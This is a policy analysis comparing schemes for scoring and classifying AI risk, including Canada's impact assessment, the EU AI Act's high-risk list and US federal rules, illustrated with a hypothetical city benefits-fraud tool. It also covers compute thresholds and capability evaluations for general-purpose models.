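Regulators still need a test for when residual risk is low enough. British safety law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, until the residual risk is "acceptable", but it gives no figure for what is acceptable.

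The city's tool shows how the British test works. Without further safeguards, the tool causes 400 delays and 4 evictions a year. Suppose the city values the harm of each delay at €500 and each eviction at €50,000. Each row of this table assumes that the city has already taken the measures in the rows above. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Value of that harm | Cost ÷ value |
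|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update the address file every week | €20,000 | 200 delays, 2 evictions | €200,000 | 0.1 |
| Have a second caseworker review each hold | €150,000 | 100 delays, 1 eviction | €100,000 | 1.5 |
| Replace the tool with full manual checks | €2 million | At most 100 delays, 1 eviction | €100,000 | 20 |

The city should clearly update the address file. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the second caseworker, who would cost 1.5 times the value of the harm prevented. The British test would probably require one, because that cost is not grossly disproportionate. The same test would excuse the city from manual checks. The remaining risk would be 100 delays and one eviction a year, and somebody would still have to decide whether that is acceptable. The city would save money by accepting a risk that tenants bear, which is a good reason for someone outside the city to decide.

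These calculations work only if the safeguards do what the city thinks they do. Human review is the safeguard in doubt. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), stresses that its effectiveness depends significantly on how an organisation designs and conducts it. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to the legal publisher Chambers. It found that most employers using automated recruitment tools believed the tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were often making them.

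The city's autonomy rating of 2 could be wrong for the same reason. If caseworkers dismiss only 3 of the 2,000 flags in a year and tenants later win 200 appeals, the caseworkers are barely checking the flags, and the rating should be nearer 5. How much a safeguard lowers the rating should depend on evidence like this, which the logs can provide.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada has an official questionnaire that covers most of this procedure, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). Federal departments must complete and publish an AIA before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes systems that triage applications or estimate the probability of fraud. The directive does not apply to cities, but anyone may reuse the questionnaire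 under an open licence.

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (safeguards).

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, groups served, legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | What the system can do, who built it, who is accountable |
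| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether staff can explain it, whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The type of decision, such as social assistance |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Rights, health, finances, reversibility, duration |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, sources, accuracy, bias |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the department consulted |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, fair procedure, privacy |
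| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | |

The calculation is a weighted sum with one adjustment. If a department's mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum (62 of 77 points), it deducts 15% from its raw impact score; otherwise it deducts nothing. It then divides the result by 169, and the percentage determines the level. The main duties at each level come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and, for peer review, the current Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

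| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the people affected | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Final decision by a human | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
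| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Plans for outages | None | None | Required | Required |
| Special approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also interprets the directive as requiring a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Other duties apply at every level, including testing for bias, monitoring results and telling people how to challenge a decision.

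The weights are open to criticism. Data questions are worth up to 55 points and impact questions up to 52, so the origin of the data can count for more than what happens to people. A system that scored every impact point and no others would reach 31%, which is Level II. No real system would have that profile, but the calculation shows how adding up points dilutes grave harm when there is no override. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) also shows that the form records the proportion of clients a system covers but not their number, so a programme with 300 clients and one with 3 million can both be entered as "100%".

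### The benefits tool under Canada's formula

Suppose the city fills in the Canadian form and gets 12 points for the project, 8 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 1 for the decision, 31 for impact and 29 for data. Its raw impact score is 90 out of 169, or 53%, which is Level III.

The city has also consulted tenants' groups, documented its tests for bias and allowed caseworkers to overrule the tool. It scores 63 of the 77 mitigation points, just above the threshold for a deduction. The deduction is 15% of 90, or 13.5 points, which leaves 76.5 points, or 45%, so the tool is now Level II.

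The change matters to tenants because Level III requires a human to make the final decision, staff to take courses, the city to plan for outages, and a senior official to approve the system, while Level II requires none of these. Part of the credit that moved the tool down to Level II may have come from the caseworkers' power to overrule it, so the city could use that safeguard to avoid the requirement that a human decide. The city could not remove the caseworkers and keep its score, since a change in how the system works requires a new assessment, but nothing would stop the human check from becoming a formality.

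The 15% deduction also doesn't measure how much the safeguards reduce the risk. A city that has nearly eliminated wrong flags gets the same percentage as one that has good paperwork. Riskier systems have more points deducted, 6 from a raw score of 40 and 21 from a raw score of 140. If the city had scored 61 for mitigation instead of 63, it would have received no deduction and stayed at Level III.

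This tool should stay at Level III despite the deduction. A wrongly flagged tenant is harmed as badly as before, and the city has shown only that it has procedures, not that fewer tenants lose their payments. The deduction does give departments a reason to add safeguards early, and it can't move a system with a very high score out of Level IV. But a better rule would set the level from the raw score and then relax particular duties where the evidence supports it. For instance, if a year of logs showed that wrong holds had fallen from 400 to 40, the city might review the tool less often, but a human would still make the final decision.

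### When organisations score themselves

The department that wants to use the system fills in the Canadian form, and many of the answers depend partly on its judgement. One example is *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, published by the federal employment department, Employment and Social Development Canada. It covers a machine-learning model that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefits by whether the amount is likely to change. Staff can then close the cases where the model predicts no change. The model scored 30 points on an older version of the form, which placed it at Level I.

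The department answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, that the stakes were not very high and that the economic impact would be little to none. It also acknowledged that, at worst, the model could put someone who is owed more money in the "no change" group. Staff make random checks and recalculate a claim if the claimant asks, which gives some protection, but a claimant who doesn't know about the missing money has no reason to ask. Of the 30 points, 18 came from the questions about data, 4 from a connection to other computer systems and 1 from the economic effect on claimants.

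Under the Government of Canada's guide, peer reviewers first check a department's answers against the evidence to confirm the system's level, and they stop if they find discrepancies that the department has not resolved. But peer review is required only from Level II up, so a system that its department wrongly scores at Level I does not have to be reviewed. An authority could close this gap by having outsiders rescore a random sample of Level I systems each year.

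The form also makes it easy to aim for a particular level. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) notes that the Canadian website calculates the score in real time as the user answers. A user near a cut-off can therefore see which answers would bring the system below it. In the employment department's version, using several data sources and connecting to other systems added 4 points each. Under that scoring, a city that convinced itself that neither applied would go from 90 points to 82 and reach Level II without any deduction. It could do this without lying, by interpreting "multiple different sources" in its own favor.

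Free-text explanations would make such readings easier to spot, but they are rare. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of Canada's system for sorting visa applications, found that only nine of the 65 risk questions in its assessment asked for a long explanation.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to select the option with the lowest score. This is strict for mitigation questions, because a department gets no points for a safeguard it isn't sure about. But on risk questions, a department that never investigated a danger gets a lower score than one that investigated and found it. Unknown risks should get the highest score until the department knows the answer.

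### When to score again

A risk score describes a system as it was when someone filled in the form. Canadian departments must complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, work in fast-changing conditions or are rated Level III or IV.

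Deciding which changes count as significant is harder. The Government of Canada's guide includes better analytical capabilities, a different group of clients or a new service, but not routine maintenance, security patches or retraining that doesn't significantly affect how the system works. According to its register entry, the city lowered the cut-off for flags in January 2027, so more tenants have to wait. The guide's examples don't include such a change, and the city could describe it as a routine adjustment. A numerical rule would be clearer, such as requiring a new score whenever the share of flagged claims changes by more than a quarter.

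The questionnaire changes too. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page lists 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, compared with 65 and 41 today. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the government has also adjusted the scoring formula. The employment department's 30 points therefore can't be compared directly with a score out of today's 169. A register should show the version of the form and the date next to every score. It could also give each score an expiry date, after which the use is treated as one level higher until the city scores it again.

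## Existing scoring schemes and how well they work

Canada's questionnaire produces a numerical score, which is unusual among official schemes. The EU and the US federal government instead define one category of uses that need stricter control, and whoever builds or runs a system decides whether it falls into that category. Several other schemes rate a use on a set of factors but have no legal force of their own.

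### The EU's list of high-risk uses

An AI system can count as high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act in two ways. The first covers AI in products such as medical devices that product safety law requires an outside body to check before sale. The second covers particular uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

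Under Annex III, a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, so nobody has to estimate how often the system fails or how many people it affects. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base that purpose on everything the provider publishes, including advertisements. A provider whose sales material promotes high-risk uses can't avoid the classification by excluding those uses in its terms of service. A customer can also take on the provider's duties by changing the system's purpose. If the city bought an ordinary document sorter and set it to pick out suspicious claims, the city could become the provider of a high-risk system.

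The list is exhaustive, so the Annex III duties don't apply to a use that isn't on it, however dangerous that use is. The Commission has to review the list every year and can add uses through a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under powers granted in the AI Act.

As a result, some tools that could do similar harm are classified differently. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, lists as high-risk a tool that flags applications for sickness benefits as possible fraud, but not one that checks whether a claim on private health insurance is valid, because Annex III covers the pricing of health insurance but not the handling of claims. A false alarm from either tool could leave a sick person without money. Support that a family receives as a tax remission also falls outside Annex III, since the Commission does not count it as a benefit.

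### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

A provider can exempt a system with a listed purpose if the system meets any one of four conditions. The examples come from the Commission's draft.

| Condition | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Pointing out contradictions in a finished decision | Offering a substantially different decision |
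| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed eligibility checks for quality control | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions that apply to a claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

The provider judges for itself whether its system meets one of the conditions, records its reasons and registers the system. The conditions all concern the system's role in a decision, and the draft allows no separate test of how dangerous the system is. A system that meets one condition may count as posing no significant risk even if some risks remain.

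A tool's role in a decision is an imperfect measure of how dangerous it is. The draft exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, because the official must still review the relevant parts of the reports. In practice, that review may not happen. If a busy official reads only the summary and it leaves out a diagnosis, the claimant loses the benefit.

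Elsewhere the draft is stricter about human checks. A provider can't take a system out of the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve its output, because high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. Splitting a system into harmless-looking modules doesn't work either, because the Commission would classify the combination, including a group of AI agents that act together.

A system with a listed purpose is always high-risk if it *profiles* people, regardless of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or finances. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules, it can fine the provider.

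The European Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI were due on 2 February 2026, and the delay helped speed up the law that postponed the high-risk duties, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission published the draft on 19 May. The final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). It won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

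### The US high-impact category

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Defining High-Risk, High-Reward AI* describes how the United States had not yet settled in 2023 which uses of AI counted as high-risk. OMB has since settled this for the federal government's own systems. Its April 2025 memo M-25-21 calls an AI use *high-impact* when the output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety.

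The memo also lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact. An agency can rebut the presumption for a particular use if it documents why the use doesn't meet the definition. For the remaining uses, it must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, keep human oversight and give people a way to appeal. An agency that can't do all of this has to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

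"Principal basis" is harder to apply than a list of purposes, because it depends on how staff use the output. Two offices with the same software could classify it differently and both be right. The category also lets agencies classify their own systems leniently. An auditor could test the definition by re-examining a sample of the 110 systems that agencies removed from the category in the 2025 inventory.

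### The SCSP framework

The *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* would have regulators do the scoring themselves. It comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy organisation, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (JHUAPL). Its premise is that regulators cannot examine every use of AI and so need a way to choose among them.

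The regulator first asks whether a use has foreseeable harms or benefits large enough to justify a closer look. If it does, the regulator rates ten categories of harm and ten corresponding categories of benefit.

| | Size | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | How acute, how widespread, how unevenly spread, how long-lasting | Probability, frequency, difficulty of detection, lack of choice |
| Benefits | How acute, how widespread, how evenly spread, how long-lasting | Probability, frequency |

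Difficulty of detection is a useful addition to the factors in the previous section, because a mistake that tenants can't recognise may go on for months.

The ratings can be words or numbers from 1 to 5. SCSP and JHUAPL warn that a 4 is not exactly twice a 2, but they suggest combining the ratings with weighted averages and totals, which treat the numbers as amounts. The regulator also chooses the final test, which might be whether any single category of harm passes a threshold, whether the total does, or whether the harms outweigh the benefits.

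The result is a decision on whether a use is "highly consequential", and a use can qualify because it is very beneficial. The regulator then decides how to respond, and might set limits, offer incentives or ban the use. SCSP and JHUAPL also recommend periodic reassessment and a public registry of past classifications.

The framework came out of roundtables with regulators, academics, civil society and industry, and its developers describe it as a starting point that needs more input. Roundtables can improve the list of factors, but they can't show whether two regulators would give the same use the same score.

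### Other methods without legal force

Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a panel that advised the federal government, proposed five levels of "criticality" in 2019, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. Level 1 systems would need no special measures. Level 2 would bring duties such as transparency and published risk assessments, and Level 3 could require approval before use. At Level 4, supervisors could monitor the system continuously through a live connection. Level 5 systems would be fully or partly banned. The proposal never became law, but its steps were more gradual than the AI Act's. Almost no duties apply to a system just below the Act's high-risk threshold, whereas under the German plan such a system would have faced only somewhat fewer duties than one just above it.

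HUDERIA is a method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and a Council committee adopted it in November 2024. The assessor analyses the system's setting, consults the people affected, rates the possible impacts and writes a plan to reduce them. The ratings cover how severe an impact is, how many people it affects, whether it is reversible and how likely it is. Countries that join the Council's AI treaty must have some way of managing such risks, but they don't have to use HUDERIA.

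Its main advantage over a form that an official fills in alone is consultation. Tenants could tell the city, for example, that a two-week delay often means a bounced rent payment and a bank charge, which the housing office may not have known. But consultation takes time, and the results are hard to compare across cities because each one consults different people.

In *AI Risk Assessment* (2024), Claudio Novelli and colleagues move further away from fixed categories. They adapt a model from climate science in which risk depends on a hazard, the people or things exposed to it, their vulnerability and the available response. The assessor applies this model to concrete scenarios. For the city, one scenario might combine an outdated address file, tenants who have just moved, their lack of savings and a caseworker with ten minutes per claim. If the city updates the file every week, the scenario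 and its risk change, although the tool's purpose stays the same.

Novelli and colleagues then apply a proportionality test, which courts use to balance conflicting rights or interests, to judge whether catching fraud justifies this degree of interference with tenants' rights. Their scheme probably describes risk more faithfully than the others here, but it is also easy to manipulate, since a provider that writes its own scenarios can leave out the worst one.

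CORTEX, the 2025 method that estimates likelihood from a public incident database, instead sorts more than 1,200 incidents into 29 groups of technical weaknesses. It combines likelihood and impact with adjustments for law, context and remaining risk to produce a composite score. With so many layers, it is hard for a city to see which fact about its tool raised the score.

### Whether assessors agree

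A scheme that decides legal duties should give the same answer whoever applies it. The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 study by appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, which sorted 106 AI systems used in businesses under the draft AI Act. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not determine which class the other 40% belonged to.

The true share of high-risk systems in that sample could therefore have been between 18% and 58%, while the Commission had expected 5% to 15% across the market. The sample wasn't random, so it can't prove the Commission's estimate wrong. The rules have also changed since then. The final Act includes the Article 6(3) exemptions, and there are now draft guidelines with many examples. The examples settle some cases, but the exemptions add another judgement on which assessors can disagree. The Commission could measure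 the net effect cheaply by giving the same system descriptions to two groups of assessors and having only one group read the guidelines.

Automated classification appears to work better, though this may partly reflect how it was tested. *ExploreGen* (Herdel et al., 2024) used a language model to generate uses of facial recognition and classify them under the AI Act. The 25 practitioners in its user studies rated 94.5% of the classifications as accurate. However, they saw the model's answers before judging them, and people tend to accept a plausible answer. A stricter test would have the practitioners classify the uses themselves first, then compare their answers with the model's. Facial recognition is also a favourable case, because the Act covers it in unusual detail.

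Raw agreement can mislead too, because most systems are plainly low-risk. Suppose two assessors sort the same 100 systems and each calls 10 of them high-risk, but they have only 5 of these in common (the numbers are invented). They agree on 90 systems out of 100. Two people who picked 10 systems at random would agree on about 82. *Cohen's kappa*, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

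kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two assessors can agree on 90% of systems and still disagree about 10 of the 15 that either of them considered high-risk, which are the systems the law is about.

Even perfect agreement would show only that the rules are clear. To find out whether the rules cover the right uses, someone would have to compare the harm from uses inside the category with the harm from uses outside it.

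### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Unit | Factors | Output | Legal effect | Basis and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III | System with an intended purpose | Listed purpose, role in the decision, profiling | High-risk or not | Binding duties, with fines | appliedAI's 106 systems, under the draft Act |
| US memo M-25-21 | Federal agency's use case | Effect on rights or safety, role of the output | High-impact or not | Minimum practices for agencies | Agencies' own classifications |
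| SCSP and JHUAPL | Use case or class of use cases | Size and likelihood of harms and benefits | Highly consequential or not | None | Expert roundtables |
| German Data Ethics Commission | Algorithmic system | Likelihood and severity of harm | Five levels | None, advisory only | Expert deliberation |
| HUDERIA | System in its setting | Gravity, reach, reversibility, probability | Ratings and a plan to reduce harm | None by itself | Negotiation among states |
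| Novelli and colleagues | Scenario | Hazard, who is in its path, vulnerability, response | Size of risk and a proportionality judgement | None | Illustration with language models |
| CORTEX | Technical weakness in a system | Likelihood, impact, legal and technical context | Composite score | None | Records of past incidents |

### The benefits tool under three schemes

Under the AI Act, the city's tool is high-risk. The European Commission counts housing benefits among essential benefits, and one of its examples is a nearly identical system that flags applications for a human to investigate. The Commission reasons that flags determine which people face scrutiny, delay or possible refusal. No exemption is likely to apply, because the tool evaluates individual claims and a fraud score based on personal data is probably profiling. The caseworker's check doesn't change the classification, and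 neither does the number of claims, so the tool would also be high-risk in a village that used it on 50 claims a year.

The US memo doesn't apply to cities, but if a federal agency ran the tool, the use would probably be high-impact. The payment can stop as soon as the tool flags a claim, before anyone has checked it, so the flag is the only basis for making the tenant wait. An agency that thought only about final refusals could still record the opposite conclusion in good faith, because it could argue that the principal basis for refusing a claim is the caseworker's judgement and not the flag.

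The SCSP framework produces no single answer. A regulator might rate the tool's harms 4 in two of the ten categories, 2 in another and 1 in the remaining seven, for a total of 17. The regulator might then rate its benefits 3 in two categories and 1 in the other eight, for a total of 14. All the ratings and thresholds here are invented.

| Test the regulator chooses | Calculation | Highly consequential? |
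|---|---|---|
| Any harm category above 3 | Highest rating is 4 | Yes |
| Total harm above 25 | Total is 17 | No |
| Total harm greater than total benefit | 17 against 14 | Yes |

Like an average, the total dilutes two serious harms with seven trivial ones. The comparison with benefits could also easily flip. If the city convinced the regulator that savings from detected fraud deserved a 5 in each of the two benefit categories, benefits would total 18 and outweigh the harms.

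The three schemes differ mainly in how they treat human review and benefits. The AI Act ignores both when it classifies the tool. Under the US memo, human review affects whether the tool's output counts as a principal basis for a decision. The SCSP and JHUAPL scheme lets human review lower the rating for lack of choice and counts benefits separately. Ignoring human review, as the AI Act does, is the safest approach for tenants, because a caseworker's review is easy to promise and hard to verify. Whether the law should also ignore benefits is more contentious.

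### Is the AI Act really based on risk?

The legal scholar Martin Ebers supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the AI Act don't follow the risk-based approach its drafters claimed to take. He makes three main criticisms of how the Act sorts uses.

The AI Act has no rule for weighing risks against benefits as clear as the one in EU medical device law, which lets a manufacturer keep a risk that the benefits outweigh. Under that rule, an opaque model that finds more tumours than a transparent one might be acceptable. Similarly, if caseworkers picking claims by hunch would wrongly hold 600 payments a year (an invented figure), compared with 400 for the city's tool, the tool would be the safer option despite its high-risk label. The Bipartisan Policy Center has asked whether to judge AI in absolute terms or against the manual process it replaces.

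This criticism is weaker than it seems. A high-risk label is not a ban, so the city could keep its better tool but would have to pay for logs, testing and oversight. The Commission must also consider benefits when it adds a use to Annex III. Ebers also makes a criticism that conflicts with this one. He doubts that a risk-based law can protect fundamental rights at all, because a violation is unlawful even if it is small or useful to others. If he is right, weighing tenants' rights against the city's savings would make the Act worse.

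His criticism of the evidence is stronger. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations that used closed questions and suggested answers, and it acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Neither the Act nor its supporting documents explain how the drafters chose the listed areas, and Parliament and Council added more during negotiations with little justification. Some of this was unavoidable in the first version of the list because nobody had been required to report harms from AI, but that would be a poor reason to leave the list unchanged once reports come in.

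Ebers's last criticism is that nobody assesses the individual case. A tool that finds duplicate files can fall under Annex III because of the sector it is used in, and its provider then has to show that an exemption applies. A risky system just outside the list, such as the tool that checks health insurance claims, is largely unregulated. The Commission's draft supports this criticism for systems on the list, because it rules out any independent assessment of danger under Article 6(3). Ebers thinks the Commission could fix much of this without a new Act by using its power to amend the list and the exemptions on the basis of evidence.

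In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the 2026 amendment missed that opportunity. Raposo thinks the changes were mostly cosmetic and gave more time but left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

### What the risk pyramid leaves out

The Commission explains the Act with a pyramid of four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Gil Gasiola argues in *Rebuilding the pyramid* that this picture is wrong in ways that matter for compliance. If the level decides which rules apply, each system must have exactly one level, and the pyramid does not meet that condition.

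The main problem is the "limited risk" level, which stands for transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. A chatbot that interviews benefit claimants and assesses their eligibility would have these duties but also be high-risk, so it would belong to two levels at once. *Risk levels*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, presents limited risk as a level but adds that its duties also apply within high-risk systems. Gasiola treats transparency as a parallel set of rules that can apply at any level.

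The pyramid also has no level for systems that Article 6(3) exempts from the high-risk duties. Their providers must still document and register them, which the maker of a spam filter doesn't have to do. Gasiola gives these systems their own level and replaces the pyramid with a series of yes-or-no questions.

Because of these mistakes, a provider that relies on the pyramid could find its system under "high risk" and miss the transparency duties, or get an exemption and assume it has nothing left to file. The European Parliament still included a version of the pyramid in the research note it updated in October 2026.

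### The case for a fixed list

A provider can check a list before spending money on development. The European Commission argues that a closed list keeps the rules targeted, avoids burdening most systems in the eight areas and classifies systems the same way in every member state. A list also leaves less room for the self-scoring that could move the city's tool from one Canadian level to another, because a provider can understate likelihood or severity more easily than it can deny that its tool is for benefits.

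Looking up a system on a list also takes much less staff time than assessing it in full. Suppose an authority had to classify 10,000 systems and each official worked 220 eight-hour days a year. If a full assessment took five days per system, the work would occupy about 227 officials for a year. If looking up a system on a list took half an hour, it would occupy about three. These numbers are invented, but the gap would be large under most assumptions.

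The saving depends on the list being clear. If 40% of systems were too ambiguous to look up, as in appliedAI's sample, and each needed the five-day assessment, the authority would need about 93 officials, and most of the work would go into the unclear cases. The Annex III part of the Commission's draft runs to nearly 150 pages, which suggests that even a short list can require a lot of interpretation.

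A list and a score are better used for different decisions. The list should determine which legal duties apply, because companies need to know that in advance and courts need to be able to check it. The authority could then use a score to decide which listed systems to inspect first, where a rough answer is good enough and a mistake wastes one visit. The village with 50 claims and the city with 40,000 would have the same duties, but the authority would inspect the city first.

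## Measuring the risk of general-purpose models

Use registers and risk scores both depend on knowing what a system is for. The city's tool has a known purpose, but the general-purpose model underneath it may also write advertisements, correct computer code and help a criminal build ransomware. Averaging the scores for all these uses would hide the high risk from ransomware, while taking the highest score would put nearly every capable model at the top level. Both methods would also miss most misuse, because criminals don't register their uses.

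Regulators look at the model itself. They decide which models need attention by how much computation went into training, and then require developers to test what those models can do. Researchers are also trying to estimate how much harm those abilities would cause.

### Training-compute thresholds

Laws count computation in *operations*, each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb gives the total for training a language model:

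training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (100 billion) × (20 trillion) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about an eighth of California's 10^26.

The AI Act presumes that a model above the EU threshold has "high impact capabilities" and so poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable. California's SB 53 has no such provision, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations falls outside the law, however capable it is.

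A compute threshold is attractive because developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and small companies can see at once that the law doesn't apply to them. But compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves only a proxy for the harm it could cause.

The link between computation and ability also weakens over time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data and model designs let developers reach the same ability with less computation. A model can also make up for a smaller training run by working longer on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it reasons at length or makes many attempts. The smaller model would be under both thresholds, and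 the EU's threshold does not count computation at the time of use.

Meanwhile, more and more models pass any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast the numbers from trends up to 2023:

| Threshold | Public models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

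An old threshold thus covers many models that are no longer exceptional and misses small, capable ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26. This would exempt the unexceptional models but miss more of the small, capable ones. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the number but sets no formula for doing so. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

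*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* suggests using compute as a first filter, which is still reasonable. An authority can use it to decide which developers should have to test their models, but it does little to predict what the tests will find.

### How a test result becomes a finding about risk

A *capability evaluation* gives a model a set of tasks and records how many it completes. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, determines much of what providers test. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the AI; and harmful manipulation. Government testers examine similar areas. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*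 (2025), its AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for two years on cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people.

A score on such a test means little until someone has decided which score would be worrying. Under the Code, providers have to make that decision in advance, by defining *risk tiers*. A template from METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, bases the tiers on capabilities. The process runs roughly like this:

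1. The provider describes how the model could contribute to serious harm.
2. It defines tiers of ability and the safeguards that each tier requires.
3. It tests the model with strong *elicitation*, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training that bring out the model's best performance. A determined criminal would use them too.
4. It compares the result with the tiers and leaves a safety margin.
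5. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and so whether to go on developing the model or to release it.

If a tier starts when a model can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks, a provider might leave a safety margin by applying that tier's safeguards from 35% (both numbers are invented). The margin has to allow for progress after the test, which has been fast. AISI measures models' cyber abilities by the length of task they can complete. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, as The Decoder reports. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, and two later models substantially exceeded the new trend as well. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as the best models could six months earlier.

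The Code's safety chapter mainly covers the four duties in Article 55 of the AI Act, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure, and track and report serious incidents. CSET considers the chapter far stricter than current industry practice. But it has the same weakness as Canada's questionnaire, because providers write their own criteria for acceptable risk. Two companies with identical test results could reach opposite decisions and both comply with the Code, unless someone outside checks their reasoning.

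Even a well-run test measures a model's ability, not the chance that someone will use it to do harm. The gap is widest in biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) distinguishes between giving people information, helping them with design and helping them complete the whole chain of work. Models give so much help with information that the tests no longer show differences between them. They also help substantially with design. Their measured help with the whole chain is low and uncertain, and it does not rise steadily from one model to the next. A regulator who saw only the information tests would conclude that the danger had reached its maximum.

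The most relevant evidence comes from *uplift trials*, in which people attempt a task with and without the model. But only Anthropic runs these trials with experts, they follow no common standard, and outsiders can't repeat them.

### Quantitative risk modelling

The Code also calls for providers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but doesn't define the term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on which methods qualify.

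One of the most detailed attempts so far comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated how AI changes the yearly damage from cyberattacks. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack. They chose nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.
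2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The probability breaks down further into the stages of an attack, taken from a public catalogue of hacking tactics called MITRE ATT&CK.
3. Estimate all of these for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
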